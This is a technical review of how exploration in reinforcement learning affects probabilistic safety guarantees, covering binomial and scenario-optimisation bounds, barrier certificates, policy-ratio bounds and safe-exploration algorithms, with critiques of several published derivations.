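# How exploration affects the tightness of probabilistic safety guarantees in reinforcement learning

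## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says and where exploration enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A probabilistic safety guarantee puts an upper limit on the fraction of runs in which the trained agent breaks a stated safety rule, with a small chance that the limit is wrong. Engineers want such guarantees for robots, vehicles and power grids, where a neural network makes the decisions and nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in a situation it has rarely met. The guarantee comes from watching the agent run. How useful it is depends partly on which situations the agent met while learning, and therefore on exploration, which means trying actions and visiting states that the agent's current behaviour would not lead to.

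A standard toy problem is a cart that balances a hinged pole. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the usual version, in which the agent pushes the cart left or right and earns points for as long as the pole stays up. The state is the list of numbers that describes the situation, here the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The action is the push. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A run, or trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions from a start state to the end of the trial.

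Researchers model all this as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Fix a policy π and a distribution ρ of start states, and every run τ has a probability:

$$\Pr(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

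The tester usually does not know P, so they cannot add up these products over all the bad runs. They can only run the policy many times and count how many of the runs are bad.

### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Goodall and colleagues describe safety as "nothing bad ever happens". A breach occurs at a definite moment in the run and can't be undone later. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) require the cart to stay within 0.35 m of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of upright, with further limits on both speeds. A run fails if it crosses any limit once. Some rules, such as a cap on a vehicle's average speed over a stretch of road, can be judged only on the whole run. For that reason, in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately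 Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) label runs "safe" or "unsafe" instead of states.

The violation probability V(π) is the chance that one run of the policy, started as in deployment, breaks the rule. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) distinguishes a limit on this probability from a limit on average cost, the other common way to write a safety constraint. A cart that overshoots by 2 cm in half its runs has an average overshoot of 1 cm, and so does one that overshoots by a metre in one run out of a hundred.

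Suppose the tester runs a finished cart policy 1,000 times and sees 60 failures. The observed rate is 6%, but another thousand runs would give a slightly different count. An exact binomial calculation puts the true violation probability between about 3.8% and 8.9%, with a chance of at most 0.1% that the sample was freakish enough to make this false. That 0.1% is the confidence parameter, δ. The distance between the two ends, here about five percentage points, is the bound width. In symbols,

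$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big(\underline{V}\le V(\pi)\le \overline{V}\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The 8.9% describes the cart's behavior and the 0.1% describes the chance that the tester's sample was misleading, but the two are easy to confuse. Most papers write ε for the cap on the violation probability, but they differ in how they use "confidence". Curcio and colleagues state their results "with confidence at least 1 − δ", while Prashant and Easwaran use "confidence" for δ itself, which they set to 0.001. In both papers, a smaller δ is stricter.

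The calculation holds only if the policy stays fixed during the test, the runs are independent, and they start the way deployment runs will start. Prashant and Easwaran assume that their sampled runs represent deployment and call this assumption trivial, but it isn't trivial when someone chooses the start states deliberately. Curcio and colleagues tested the same cart policy, trained with a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, from two sets of start states. It broke the limits in 13.66% of runs from the smaller set and 20.20% of runs from the larger one. A violation probability therefore means little unless the start distribution is reported with it.

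A probabilistic guarantee is weaker than a proof but can take much less computation. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) contrasts sampling with formal verification, which proves a property for every input in a set. Proving even a one-step property of a typical network is NP-hard, so the worst-case effort can grow very quickly with the network's size. In the survey's timings for mapping a policy's unsafe inputs on the VCAS benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. One-step proofs also miss failures that build up over a long run, such as a gradual drift off the track, which is a good reason to sample whole runs.

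### Barrier certificates and the regions they draw

A single violation probability does not show where in the state space the danger lies. A barrier certificate adds this information. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, with B(s) ≥ 0 on the states that count as safe. From any state with B ≥ 0, the policy must lead to another state with B ≥ 0, so a run that starts inside the region stays there. B must depend on the whole state, because a pole leaning ten degrees may be inside the region if it is swinging back towards upright but outside if it is falling fast.

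The classical version comes with a proof. Curcio and colleagues take a simplified linear model of the cart, compute a linear controller for it, and find a matrix **P** for which sᵀ**P**s shrinks at every step. If the model is right, no run leaves the ellipsoid of states with sᵀ**P**s ≤ 1. A neural network in an environment with unknown dynamics normally has no such proof, so its certificate is approximate. Prashant and Easwaran fit two certificates to the same sampled runs, a strict one that tolerates few violations and a lenient one that tolerates more. The strict region lies inside the lenient one.

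The certified region is the set of states that the data or the proof shows to be safe to the required degree. The undetermined region is the set of states that pass the lenient test but fail the strict one. For the cart, these would be states with the pole tilted far over or the cart near the end of its track, from which some runs recovered and others did not. Prashant and Easwaran call these states "tentatively unsafe". (Their paper's introduction swaps the two regions when it defines the term, but the section on retraining has them right.) A certificate fitted to data can be wrong, and Marzari and colleagues remark that such certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it.

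### Three meanings of "tighter"

In the simplest sense, a guarantee is tighter when it gives a narrower interval for a fixed policy. If the tester runs the same cart policy 10,000 times and sees 600 failures, the interval at the same δ shrinks from 3.8–8.9% to about 5.2–6.8%. The extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't change how dangerous the cart is.

"Tighter" can also mean that the map has a larger certified region, a smaller undetermined one, or a boundary closer to the true edge of safety. The map too can be tightened with the policy held fixed. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes a procedure that starts from a learned function scoring how safe each state is. The procedure samples start states from the region above a threshold score and simulates the controller from each of them. If any run fails, it raises the threshold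 to the highest score among the failures, which excludes those states, and samples again until it finds no failures or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Here the region shrinks as the estimate improves, because the first guess was too generous.

Finally, a guarantee can improve because the policy improves. Suppose the cart is retrained and now fails 20 of 1,000 fresh test runs. The interval is about 0.8–3.9%. The upper end has dropped by five points because the cart falls less often. The width has also dropped, from five points to three, even though the number of test runs is the same, because the count of a rarer event varies less by chance. So a narrower interval after retraining doesn't show that anyone has measured more precisely. When the guarantee is based on a plain count of failures, exploration during training can affect the width only by changing how often the policy fails.

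Studies often mix these meanings. Prashant and Easwaran, who compare added noise with generated states, recompute their bounds after a second phase of training, so their narrower intervals apply to changed policies. Curcio and colleagues report a verified region for the cart 6.14 times as large as their initial one, but they retrained the policy at each enlargement. The two regions also have different kinds of guarantee. The smaller one rests on a proof about a linear controller, and the larger one on a statistical test of a neural network, with ε and δ both at 1%. If the factor of 6.14 is a ratio of volumes in the cart's four-dimensional state space, the region grew by about 57% along each axis on average. On the same assumption, the factor of 224.04 for their twelve-dimensional quadrotor drone is also about 57% per axis. From here on, this report uses "narrower interval", "larger certified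 region" and "lower violation probability" for the three meanings.

### Noise and aim

A policy largely determines which states it visits. Once the cart's policy balances well, the pole stays within a few degrees of upright nearly all the time, so training collects little data near the edge of the safe region. A gust or a worn bearing can then tip the pole into states where the network has had little training. Trainers have two broad ways to provide that training.

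Random perturbation adds undirected noise. In its simplest form, epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent ignores its policy and takes a random action with probability ε (this ε is not the cap on violations). Prashant and Easwaran use ε = 0.2, which would mean about ten random pushes per second on a cart that acts 50 times a second. Action noise is gentler because it adds a small random amount to the policy's chosen push. In their noise-trained variant, Curcio and colleagues use a standard deviation of 1% of the physical limit, or 0.1 N on a cart with a 10 N limit, and also distort the agent's observations by about 5%.

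Parameter noise disturbs the policy's weights, which changes the agent's behaviour in a consistent way for a whole run. Curcio and colleagues train this way throughout. They add a random vector to the weights in one copy of the network, subtract it in another, run both copies, and shift the weights towards whichever did better. Transition noise disturbs the environment, for instance by adding a random amount to each next state. Domain randomisation, a closely related method, varies the cart's mass or friction between training environments. Curcio and colleagues warn that overly broad randomisation can produce situations no policy could survive, from which the agent learns nothing.

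Targeted generation selects or creates training situations for being near a safety boundary. Prashant and Easwaran search recorded runs for those that passed through or close to the undetermined region, then restart training from the states where those runs began. They also generate states that no run has visited, using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a short code and can turn codes back into states. They draw codes that fall between the strict and lenient boundaries. Starting a run from a generated state requires a simulator that can be set to that state.

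Adversarial disturbances come from a second learner that controls features of the environment and gains whenever the agent loses reward. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe the usual scheme, in which the two learners take turns updating, and note that it is difficult to keep them evenly matched. A fourth method samples at the edge of the certified region and tries to expand it. Curcio and colleagues stretch their ellipsoid along one axis, look for failures in the enlarged region, add the failing cases to the training set and retrain. If no retrained policy passes the test, they return to the last policy that passed and try another axis.

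Adding noise doesn't require knowing where the unsafe states are, and it works with almost any simulator. In theory, its weakness is that small independent perturbations tend to cancel out and a competent policy corrects most of the rest, so few runs get near the unsafe boundary. Targeted generation is designed to produce runs near the boundary, but it depends on an estimate of the boundary made from data with few samples there.

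### Safety while learning, safety afterwards

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt a definition of safe reinforcement learning that covers constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This includes two different problems. In a simulator, the cart can fall over a hundred thousand times without harm, and only the finished policy has to be safe. On hardware, every fall during training matters too, so a trainer may use a shield, which replaces any action that would take the agent out of the known safe set. Shields protect the learning process, but they also keep the agent away from the states it has the least data about.

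A guarantee for the finished policy has to concern the policy as it will run. If the cart trained with random pushes and will run without them, a failure count taken with the pushes on describes a different policy. So does any count taken before the last round of training. Curcio and colleagues therefore restart verification from scratch whenever they change the network, and they claim the guarantee only for the final policy that passes. Such re-certification requires new runs and also gives bad policies more chances to pass. Each test at δ = 1% has up to a 1% chance of passing a policy that should fail, so over ten attempts the chance of passing at least one bad policy can approach 10%, unless the tester divides δ among the attempts.

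A fair comparison between noise and targeted generation has to count all the runs each method uses to train the policy, locate the boundary, and test the result. For the same total number of runs, which way of exploring gives the tighter valid guarantee, and in which of the three senses?

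## Theory: bounds computed from sampled runs

### Counting the failures of a fixed policy

Once training stops, certifying a policy is much like estimating the bias of a coin. Every independent run fails with the same unknown probability V, so the number of failures K in N runs follows the binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(K=i)=\binom{N}{i}V^{i}(1-V)^{N-i}$$

Inverting this formula, known as the Clopper–Pearson method, gives the interval of 3.8–8.9% for 60 failures in 1,000 runs. The upper end is the value of V at which the probability of 60 or fewer failures is δ/2, and the lower end is the value at which the probability of 60 or more is δ/2.

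Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler but looser bound than the exact method. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed failure rate lies within √(ln(2/δ)/2N) of V. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, that margin is 6.2 percentage points, so 60 failures give an interval from 0 to 12.2%, more than twice as wide as the exact one. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it must hold even for a failure rate of one half, where counts vary most, while the exact interval narrows when failures are rare. The gap is largest when no run fails. For 1,000 runs, the one-sided upper limit is then 1 − δ^(1/N), or 0.69%, by the exact method and 5.9% by Hoeffding's.

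For moderately large counts, the exact width is close to 2z√(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the observed failure rate and z is about 3.3 at δ = 0.001. Halving the width therefore takes about four times as many runs. The formula does not depend on network size, the number of state variables, run length or the training method, so exploration can affect the width only through p.

### Fitting a certificate to the same runs

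A barrier certificate complicates the count because it has to be fitted, usually to the same runs used to test it. A certificate fitted to 1,000 runs will fit those runs better than it fits a new run.

The scenario approach applies when a designer must choose d numbers to minimise an objective function, subject to one constraint for every possible case, but can't list all the cases. The designer draws N cases at random and imposes only their constraints. They then want to know how likely the resulting design is to violate the constraint of a new case.

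The theory requires convex constraints, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. In a convex problem with d decision variables, at most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others does not change it. The design therefore depends on only a few of the samples, and the rest serve roughly as an independent test of it.

Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, extended this to designers who discard k of the constraints to get a cheaper design. They proved that if

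$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^{i}(1-\epsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final design breaks the constraint of a new case with probability at most ε. The samples must be independent and come from the distribution that matters, each sampled problem must have a unique solution, and the final design must violate every constraint the designer threw away. The designer may use any rule to choose which constraints to discard. The binomial coefficient in front of the sum is the price of that freedom.

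Their worked example, a curve-fitting problem, shows the trade-off. They fit five numbers to 2,000 data points to draw a strip around a cubic curve. The strip that contains every point has a width of 6.08, and a new point falls outside it with probability at most 1.7%. Discarding 90 points reduces the width to 2.06 but raises this bound to 9.7%, although only 4.5% of the sampled points lie outside. Each bound has a confidence parameter of 10⁻¹⁰, which limits the chance that the bound is wrong. A user who compares all ten strips in the example before choosing one has to add up these chances, which still total only 10⁻⁹.

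When d = 1, the coefficient equals one and the sum stops at k, so the theorem reduces to the coin calculation. For 60 failures in 1,000 runs, it gives a one-sided upper bound of about 8.7% on the failure probability. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) use this special case in *SPoRt* to certify a fixed policy. They score each run by how far it stayed from breaking the rule, and the only decision variable in their scenario problem is a threshold on that score.

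Singh and Easwaran applied the approach to barrier certificates for learned policies in *PAS* (2024). Prashant and Easwaran describe the method as sampling N runs of the policy and growing a region outward from the start states, which it assumes are safe. A state can join the region only if the next state is also inside it with high probability. *PAS* labels individual states, not whole runs, as safe or unsafe. Prashant and Easwaran draw a linear boundary in the compressed code of their variational autoencoder. The boundary has one weight for each number in the code plus an offset, so d = 2 for a one-number code and d = 33 for a 32-number code.

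### The corollary, and the terms exploration can move

The theorem has no closed-form solution for ε, so Prashant and Easwaran use a shorter formula, which they present as its corollary:

$$\epsilon\ \ge\ \frac{1}{N}\left(k+d-1+\sqrt{2k\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}+2(d-1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here k is the number of sampled runs that broke the rule. For N = 1,000, δ = 0.001 and d = 2, the formula gives about 0.090 with 60 violations and about 0.023 with 10. If N rises to 10,000 and the failure rate stays at 6% (600 violations), it gives about 0.069. With 60 violations in 1,000 runs and d raised to 33, it gives about 0.128.

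The tester chooses N and δ, and whoever designs the certificate chooses d. The remaining quantity, k, depends on how often the policy fails. Exploration during training can lower k by producing a policy that fails less often. In this example, reducing violations from 60 to 10 improves the bound by 6.7 percentage points, while running ten times as many tests on the unimproved policy improves it by 2.1. Exploration affects the bound only through k, and the formula has no separate term for, say, having visited uncertain states.

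Better exploration may let the designer draw a simpler boundary and so reduce d, but the designer has to fix d before looking at the test runs. The formula does not account for trying several boundaries and keeping the most convenient one.

### Does the corollary follow from the theorem?

The formula does not hold in general. When k = 0 and d = 1, every term vanishes and the formula allows ε = 0, so a single clean run would certify a perfectly safe policy at any confidence level. For the same k and d, the theorem gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/N), which is 99.9% for one run and δ = 0.001.

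The missing pieces show up when one derives a short formula from scratch. Write m for k + d − 1 and L for ln(1/δ). A standard Chernoff bound says that the binomial sum up to m is at most exp(−(Nε − m)²/2Nε) whenever Nε is larger than m. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving the quadratic gives

$$\epsilon\ \ge\ \frac{1}{N}\left(m+L+\sqrt{L^{2}+2mL}\right)$$

The corollary is this expression without the L outside the root and the L² inside it. Replacing 2Nε with 2m in the exponent would give the corollary, but m is smaller than Nε, so the substitution overstates how quickly the tail shrinks. The derivation also omits the binomial coefficient. Including it requires adding its logarithm to L.

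Prashant and Easwaran leave their proof to a supplement. A closely related formula appears in *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Xue, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), which Easwaran co-wrote. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, like a thermostat switching a heater on. The 2019 paper includes both L terms in the Chernoff expression and treats k = 0 separately, with the correct 1 − δ^(1/N). But it gives the result only for d = 1, where the coefficient equals one, so it does not justify dropping the coefficient when d is larger.

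The size of the error depends on k and d. The table gives the cap on the violation probability for N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, calculated three ways.

| Violations k | Parameters d | Corollary | Binomial sum without the coefficient | Full theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 60 | 2 | 9.0% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| 60 | 33 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 22.5% |

A two-parameter boundary loosens the bound only modestly, but with 33 parameters the coefficient is about 6 × 10²⁴ and the theorem's upper bound is nearly double the corollary's.

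Even if the coefficient is only an artefact of the proof, the corollary fails for some convex problem when k = 10 and d = 2. In *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2022) agree that the theorem is loose when k is above zero. They also restate a result of Campi and Garatti's that limits how much it can be improved. Across all convex problems and all permitted discarding rules, the worst-case chance of error is at least the binomial sum without its coefficient. For k = 10 and d = 2, that sum is about 0.0034 at the corollary's cap of 2.3%, more than three times the promised δ of 0.001. For k = 60 the sum is about 0.0005, which is below δ, so the worst-case argument doesn't refute the corollary there, though the theorem doesn't prove it either.

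Romao and colleagues also show how to remove the coefficient while keeping the bound valid. The designer discards constraints in batches whose size is a multiple of d, solves the problem again after each batch, and makes sure each batch includes the constraints that currently determine the solution. If the problem also meets a non-degeneracy condition, the plain binomial sum is a valid bound, and they prove that this bound can't be improved. Prashant and Easwaran's algorithm sets aside all the violating runs at once, before it fits anything, so this result doesn't apply to it.

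Xue and colleagues make a different mistake with d. They fit all the coefficients of a polynomial certificate to 10,000 sampled start states, then fix those coefficients and solve a second problem on the same samples with only one threshold free. They apply the theorem to the second problem with d = 1, but the theorem doesn't cover this step because the fixed coefficients already depend on the samples. In their largest example, a system with 101 state variables, they report a cap of 0.3% at a confidence parameter of 10⁻¹². Setting d = 203, to count all the variables they list for the first problem, gives about 3.2%.

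Their printed figures for problems with discarded samples also contain an arithmetic error. For a pendulum with 180 discarded samples out of 10,000, they report a bound of 2.1%, but their formula gives 3.1%. The printed number matches the formula with the square root left out. A bound of 2.1% has about a 2% chance of being wrong, rather than one in a trillion. The paper presents these figures as evidence that the scenario bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's, but in one example, with 3,559 discarded samples, the corrected scenario bound is 40.3%, which is looser than Hoeffding's 39.3%.

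Testing the solution on fresh samples solves most of this problem. Cannon (2017) analyses a two-stage process in which the designer first solves the sampled problem and then counts how often the solution fails on additional samples. He shows that this count gives tighter confidence bounds than those available for optimal or greedy discarding. In the 101-variable example, 10,000 new start states without a violation would justify the 0.3% that Xue and colleagues report, regardless of the number of coefficients.

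There is an even simpler way to bound a policy's violation probability. In Prashant and Easwaran's problem, the constraint for each sampled run is only that the run was safe, which doesn't depend on the boundary's parameters. The plain binomial bound therefore applies without a correction for d, and 60 failures in 1,000 runs give an upper bound of 8.7% whether the boundary has two parameters or 33. The correction for d is needed for a different claim, that a new run will respect the fitted boundary.

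### A lower bound needs its own argument

The results so far bound the violation probability only from above, but a two-sided interval also needs a lower bound. The corollary means that any ε above the threshold is a valid upper bound, though it is easy to misread as giving a lower bound because it begins with "ε ≥". Prashant and Easwaran substitute the count from their first optimisation problem and take the smallest permitted ε as a lower bound on the violation probability. That ε is still only an upper bound, since a policy whose true violation probability is zero also satisfies it.

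Their second problem, which they call the dual, reverses the objective and requires each run to be unsafe. Safe runs then violate the constraint, so the theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of a safe run, and subtracting that bound from one gives a lower bound for an unsafe run. For a fixed policy with 940 safe runs out of 1,000, the exact binomial version gives a lower bound of about 3.9% on the probability of an unsafe run. The corollary with k = 940 and d = 2 gives an upper bound of 1.055 on the probability of a safe run, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The intervals that Prashant and Easwaran report for their trained policies use this formula, so the intervals' lower ends have no guarantee.

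A proper two-sided result exists for fitted designs. Garatti and Campi proved it in *Risk and Complexity in Scenario Optimization* (2022). Their "complexity" is the number of sampled constraints that the solution really depends on, counted after solving the problem. In the version that tolerates violations, it includes the violated constraints as well as those that hold the solution in place. For an observed complexity k below N, one solves

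$$\binom{N}{k}t^{N-k}-\frac{\delta}{2N}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}\binom{i}{k}t^{i-k}-\frac{\delta}{6N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{4N}\binom{i}{k}t^{i-k}=0$$

The equation has two non-negative solutions. One minus the smaller solution is the upper bound on the violation probability, and one minus the larger is the lower bound, or zero if that is negative. If the problem meets a non-degeneracy condition, which roughly rules out ties between samples, the true violation probability lies between these bounds with probability at least 1 − δ.

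For N = 1,000, δ = 0.001 and a complexity of 60, the interval runs from about 3.3% to 9.8%, a width of 6.5 percentage points. The plain count on a fixed policy gives a width of 5.1 points, and the extra 1.4 points come from fitting and testing on the same data. The interval does not depend on the number of parameters d, so a 33-parameter boundary that depends on only a few runs benefits from its low complexity. Exploration again affects the interval only through an observed count.

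### When the runs come from the wrong distribution

All of these bounds apply to the distribution that produced the runs, and exploration deliberately changes that distribution. Counting failures with random pushes switched on, or from generated start states, still yields a narrow interval, but the interval is for the failure probability under those conditions rather than the one the guarantee is meant to cover.

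Re-certification removes the difficulty, but it requires new runs, which may be expensive or dangerous on hardware. So it helps to know how much of an old guarantee still holds after the policy changes.

Take an old policy with violation probability at most ε and a new one that runs in the same environment from the same start states. Suppose that in every state the new policy is at most α times as likely as the old one to choose any given action. The probability of a run is a product of start, action and transition probabilities. When one divides the new product by the old one, the start and transition probabilities cancel, even though nobody knows them. Over H steps this leaves

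$$\frac{\Pr_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{\Pr_{\text{old}}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\le\alpha^{H}$$

Adding up the probabilities of all the unsafe runs gives

$$V(\pi_{\text{new}})\le\alpha^{H}\,V(\pi_{\text{old}})\le\alpha^{H}\epsilon$$

Suppose the cart has two possible pushes and explores at a rate of 0.2, meaning it picks a push at random in one step out of five. Half of those random picks match the push the policy would have chosen. That push therefore has probability 0.9 with exploration on and 1 with it off, so α is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. When exploration is switched off, a guarantee measured with it on grows by a factor of about 2.9 over 10 steps and over a billion over 200 steps, which is four seconds of balancing at 50 pushes per second.

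No one can tighten this bound, however pessimistic it looks, without knowing more about the environment. Suppose that ten pushes to the right in a row send the cart off its track, that any interruption saves it, and that the noise-free policy always pushes right. Without noise, the cart fails every time. With noise, it completes the fatal sequence in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of runs, and multiplying 35% by 2.87 gives the noise-free failure rate of 100%. Random pushes save the cart in the other 65% of runs, so testing with noise makes the noise-free policy look safer than it is.

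The same factor determines how much data a tester would discard by keeping only the runs in which every push matched the noise-free policy. For a fixed run length, those runs have exactly the distribution the noise-free policy would produce. The tester would keep about 349 of 1,000 noisy runs if each had 10 steps, but should expect to keep none if each had 200.

The bound fails in the opposite direction, when noise-free runs are used to certify a noisy successor. The noise-free policy never takes its second-choice push, but the noisy successor sometimes does, so the ratio is infinite and this argument can't certify the noisy policy with any number of noise-free runs.

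Cloete and colleagues prove a more general version and call α the "maximum policy ratio". Their theorem also lets the start distribution and the transition probabilities change, each with its own factor. They apply the theorem during training, using a projection step to adjust every action distribution the network proposes so that it stays within α of a trusted base policy. The trainer therefore knows the bound before collecting any data with the new policy, whereas a fresh test requires that data first.

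Their policies draw continuous actions from a bell curve, and the theorem requires the new policy's curve to be strictly narrower than the base policy's. Otherwise the ratio has no upper limit, unless the two curves are identical, in which case it is one. If the mean stays the same and the standard deviation halves, α is 2 for each action variable, so with a single variable the bound grows about a million times over 20 steps. A policy with no noise has an infinite ratio to any bell curve. Noise in the base policy helps up to a point, because a wider curve leaves more room for the new policy to move its mean, and Cloete and colleagues keep their base policy fairly exploratory for that reason.

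They tested the method on a simulated robot that must reach a goal without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave a bound of 0.9% at a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁷. To keep the exponent small, they cut the control frequency tenfold and the maximum run length from 100 steps to 21. Even so, the guaranteed bound reached 10% at α = 1.12 and 100% at about α = 1.25. Bounds computed from 1,000 test runs of each new policy stayed near 2.5% over the same range. Accepting a 10% bound let the trainer reduce the mean time to the goal from 14.0 steps to about 13.7.

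For very small changes, the advance guarantee was tighter than the bound from the 1,000-run test because it was computed from the larger, more precise base sample. That advantage ends at about α = 1.05, where 0.9% multiplied by 1.05²¹ is about 2.5%. With the original limit of 100 steps, α would have to stay below roughly 1.024 to keep the bound under 10%. Cloete and colleagues name this conservatism as the main limitation of their method.

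Generated start states loosen the bound in the same theorem much less than noise does, because a run has only one start. Suppose half of the test runs start as in deployment, half start from states generated near the boundary, and nobody recorded which were which. Any deployment start is then at most twice as likely in deployment as in the test, so the bound doubles, however long the runs are. If the tester did record which were which, they can use only the deployment half. But if every run starts from generated states and deployment can also start elsewhere, the ratio of deployment to test probability has no finite limit, and the test gives no guarantee about those other starts.

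## Theory: bounds that tighten as uncertain states are visited

Some theorems give each state its own bound, which narrows as the agent collects measurements in or near that state. The formula for these bounds directly includes the states the agent visits, which a count of failures does not record.

### Certifying one neighbourhood at a time

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) considers a rover crossing unknown terrain. The map is a finite set of cells, and each cell s has a safety score g(s), which might, for example, fall as the ground gets steeper. A cell is safe if its score is at least a threshold h. The rover doesn't know the scores, but it gets a noisy measurement of the score at each cell it visits. It knows exactly where each move will take it, and it starts in a set of cells known to be safe. It also knows a Lipschitz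 constant L, which limits how much the score can change per unit of distance.

From its measurements the rover computes a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) on the score of each cell. It can then certify a new cell s if some cell s′ that it has already certified satisfies

$$l(s')-L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert\ \ge\ h$$

The left side is the worst score that s could have, assuming the score starts at its lowest plausible value at s′ and falls as steeply as L allows all the way to s. The rover must also be able to reach the new cell and return without leaving safe ground, because it could otherwise get stuck on a safe ledge. The cells that pass all these tests form the pessimistic safe set, which is the certified region in this setting.

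The optimistic safe set uses the same rule with u(s′) in place of l(s′). Roughly, it contains the cells that the rover might still certify if further measurements turn out well. The cells in the optimistic set but not in the pessimistic one correspond to the undetermined region, and the aim of exploration is to shrink it. The rover looks for certified cells next to an undetermined one, drives to whichever has the widest interval between l and u, measures there and recomputes both sets.

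Murali and colleagues describe the cells outside the optimistic set as unsafe with high probability, but their formula doesn't support that. It subtracts the slope term, so it can exclude a safe cell simply because the cell is too far away to certify. Smoothness alone is never enough to prove a cell unsafe from measurements on safe ground, since the score there could always be higher. A rover that stays on safe ground can therefore only enlarge the region it has certified as safe.

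The safety proof is a short induction. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true score at every time step. Suppose this is so. The starting cells are safe by assumption, and for any cell s that the rover certifies later,

$$g(s)\ \ge\ g(s')-L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert\ \ge\ l(s')-L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert\ \ge\ h$$

The first step follows from the Lipschitz condition, the second holds because the interval at s′ is correct, and the third follows from the expansion rule. Each new cell is therefore safe, and because the rover enters only certified cells, it never breaks the safety rule.

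The claim about the intervals is the hardest to establish. The rover decides where to measure after seeing earlier results, so a bound that assumes a sample size fixed in advance would not be valid. Murali and colleagues instead use an inequality that holds simultaneously at all times, and they divide δ among all the scores they estimate. A single δ therefore covers the whole expedition, however often the certified region changes. Unlike the guarantee with the 9% cap on failures, this one gives a violation probability of zero if the assumptions hold and the intervals contain the true values.

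### A worked example on a line

Suppose an agent starts at position 0 on a line. The true score at position s is 1 − s and the threshold is 0, so every position up to 1 is safe. The agent assumes L = 2, although the true slope is 1, and its lower bound is always 0.1 below the true score. A measurement at 0 gives a lower bound of 0.9 and certifies every position up to 0.9/2 = 0.45. A measurement at 0.45 gives a lower bound of 0.45, which extends the region by 0.225 to 0.675. Each further measurement at the edge halves the remaining distance to 0.9.

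If an agent measures only at 0, the lower bound there is 1 and the certified region ends at 0.5, even if the agent repeats the measurement until the error vanishes. Ten thousand measurements at 0 therefore certify a much smaller region than one measurement at 0 followed by one at the edge.

Staying safe while learning also limits what an agent can certify. In a simulator, where failure does no harm and a run can start anywhere, measurements at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.83 certify every position up to about 0.87 as safe. Three measurements taken only at positions already certified safe extend the certified region only to 0.79. The simulator also allows a measurement at 1.2, where the true score is −0.2. If the upper bound there is −0.1, every position within 0.05 of 1.2 is unsafe, which the cautious agent could never establish.

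### How fast the intervals narrow

In the example, the error never drops below 0.1. The rover has a similar floor. It estimates the score of a cell by averaging the measurements taken within a radius λ, and the half-width of its interval is

$$\beta(s)=L\lambda+\frac{\sigma}{\kappa(s)}\sqrt{2\big(1+\nu(s)\big)\ln\!\Big(\tfrac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+\nu(s)}\Big)}$$

Here σ describes the measurement noise and |S| is the number of cells. If all measurements within the radius count equally, κ and ν both equal the number of those measurements. The second term shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that number. The first term doesn't shrink, because neighbouring cells can differ in score by as much as Lλ. With the settings Murali and colleagues use on a 20-by-20 grid, the error is about 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it can't go below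 0.08.

They also claim that exploration ends after at most D|S|N moves, where D is the longest trip between two certified cells and N is the number of measurements needed to reduce the error to the chosen level. For that grid and an error of 0.10, this is about 1.5 million moves if no trip takes more than 38 moves. They expect far fewer in practice because each measurement also helps estimate nearby cells.

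The proof of this claim has a gap because it assumes that the rover always drives to a cell whose interval is still too wide. The algorithm gives priority to cells at the edge of the certified region, even when their intervals are already narrow, but the stopping test applies to all certified cells. So the rover could keep measuring the edge forever while some interior cell stays uncertain. Sending it to the certified cell with the widest interval, once the edge is well measured, would fix this. The safety proof doesn't depend on the claim.

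Their test on Martian terrain is hard to interpret. They report 1,979 certified cells, against 674 for an earlier algorithm. But the 40-by-40 map has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be the number of distinct safe cells.

### Where the rule comes from

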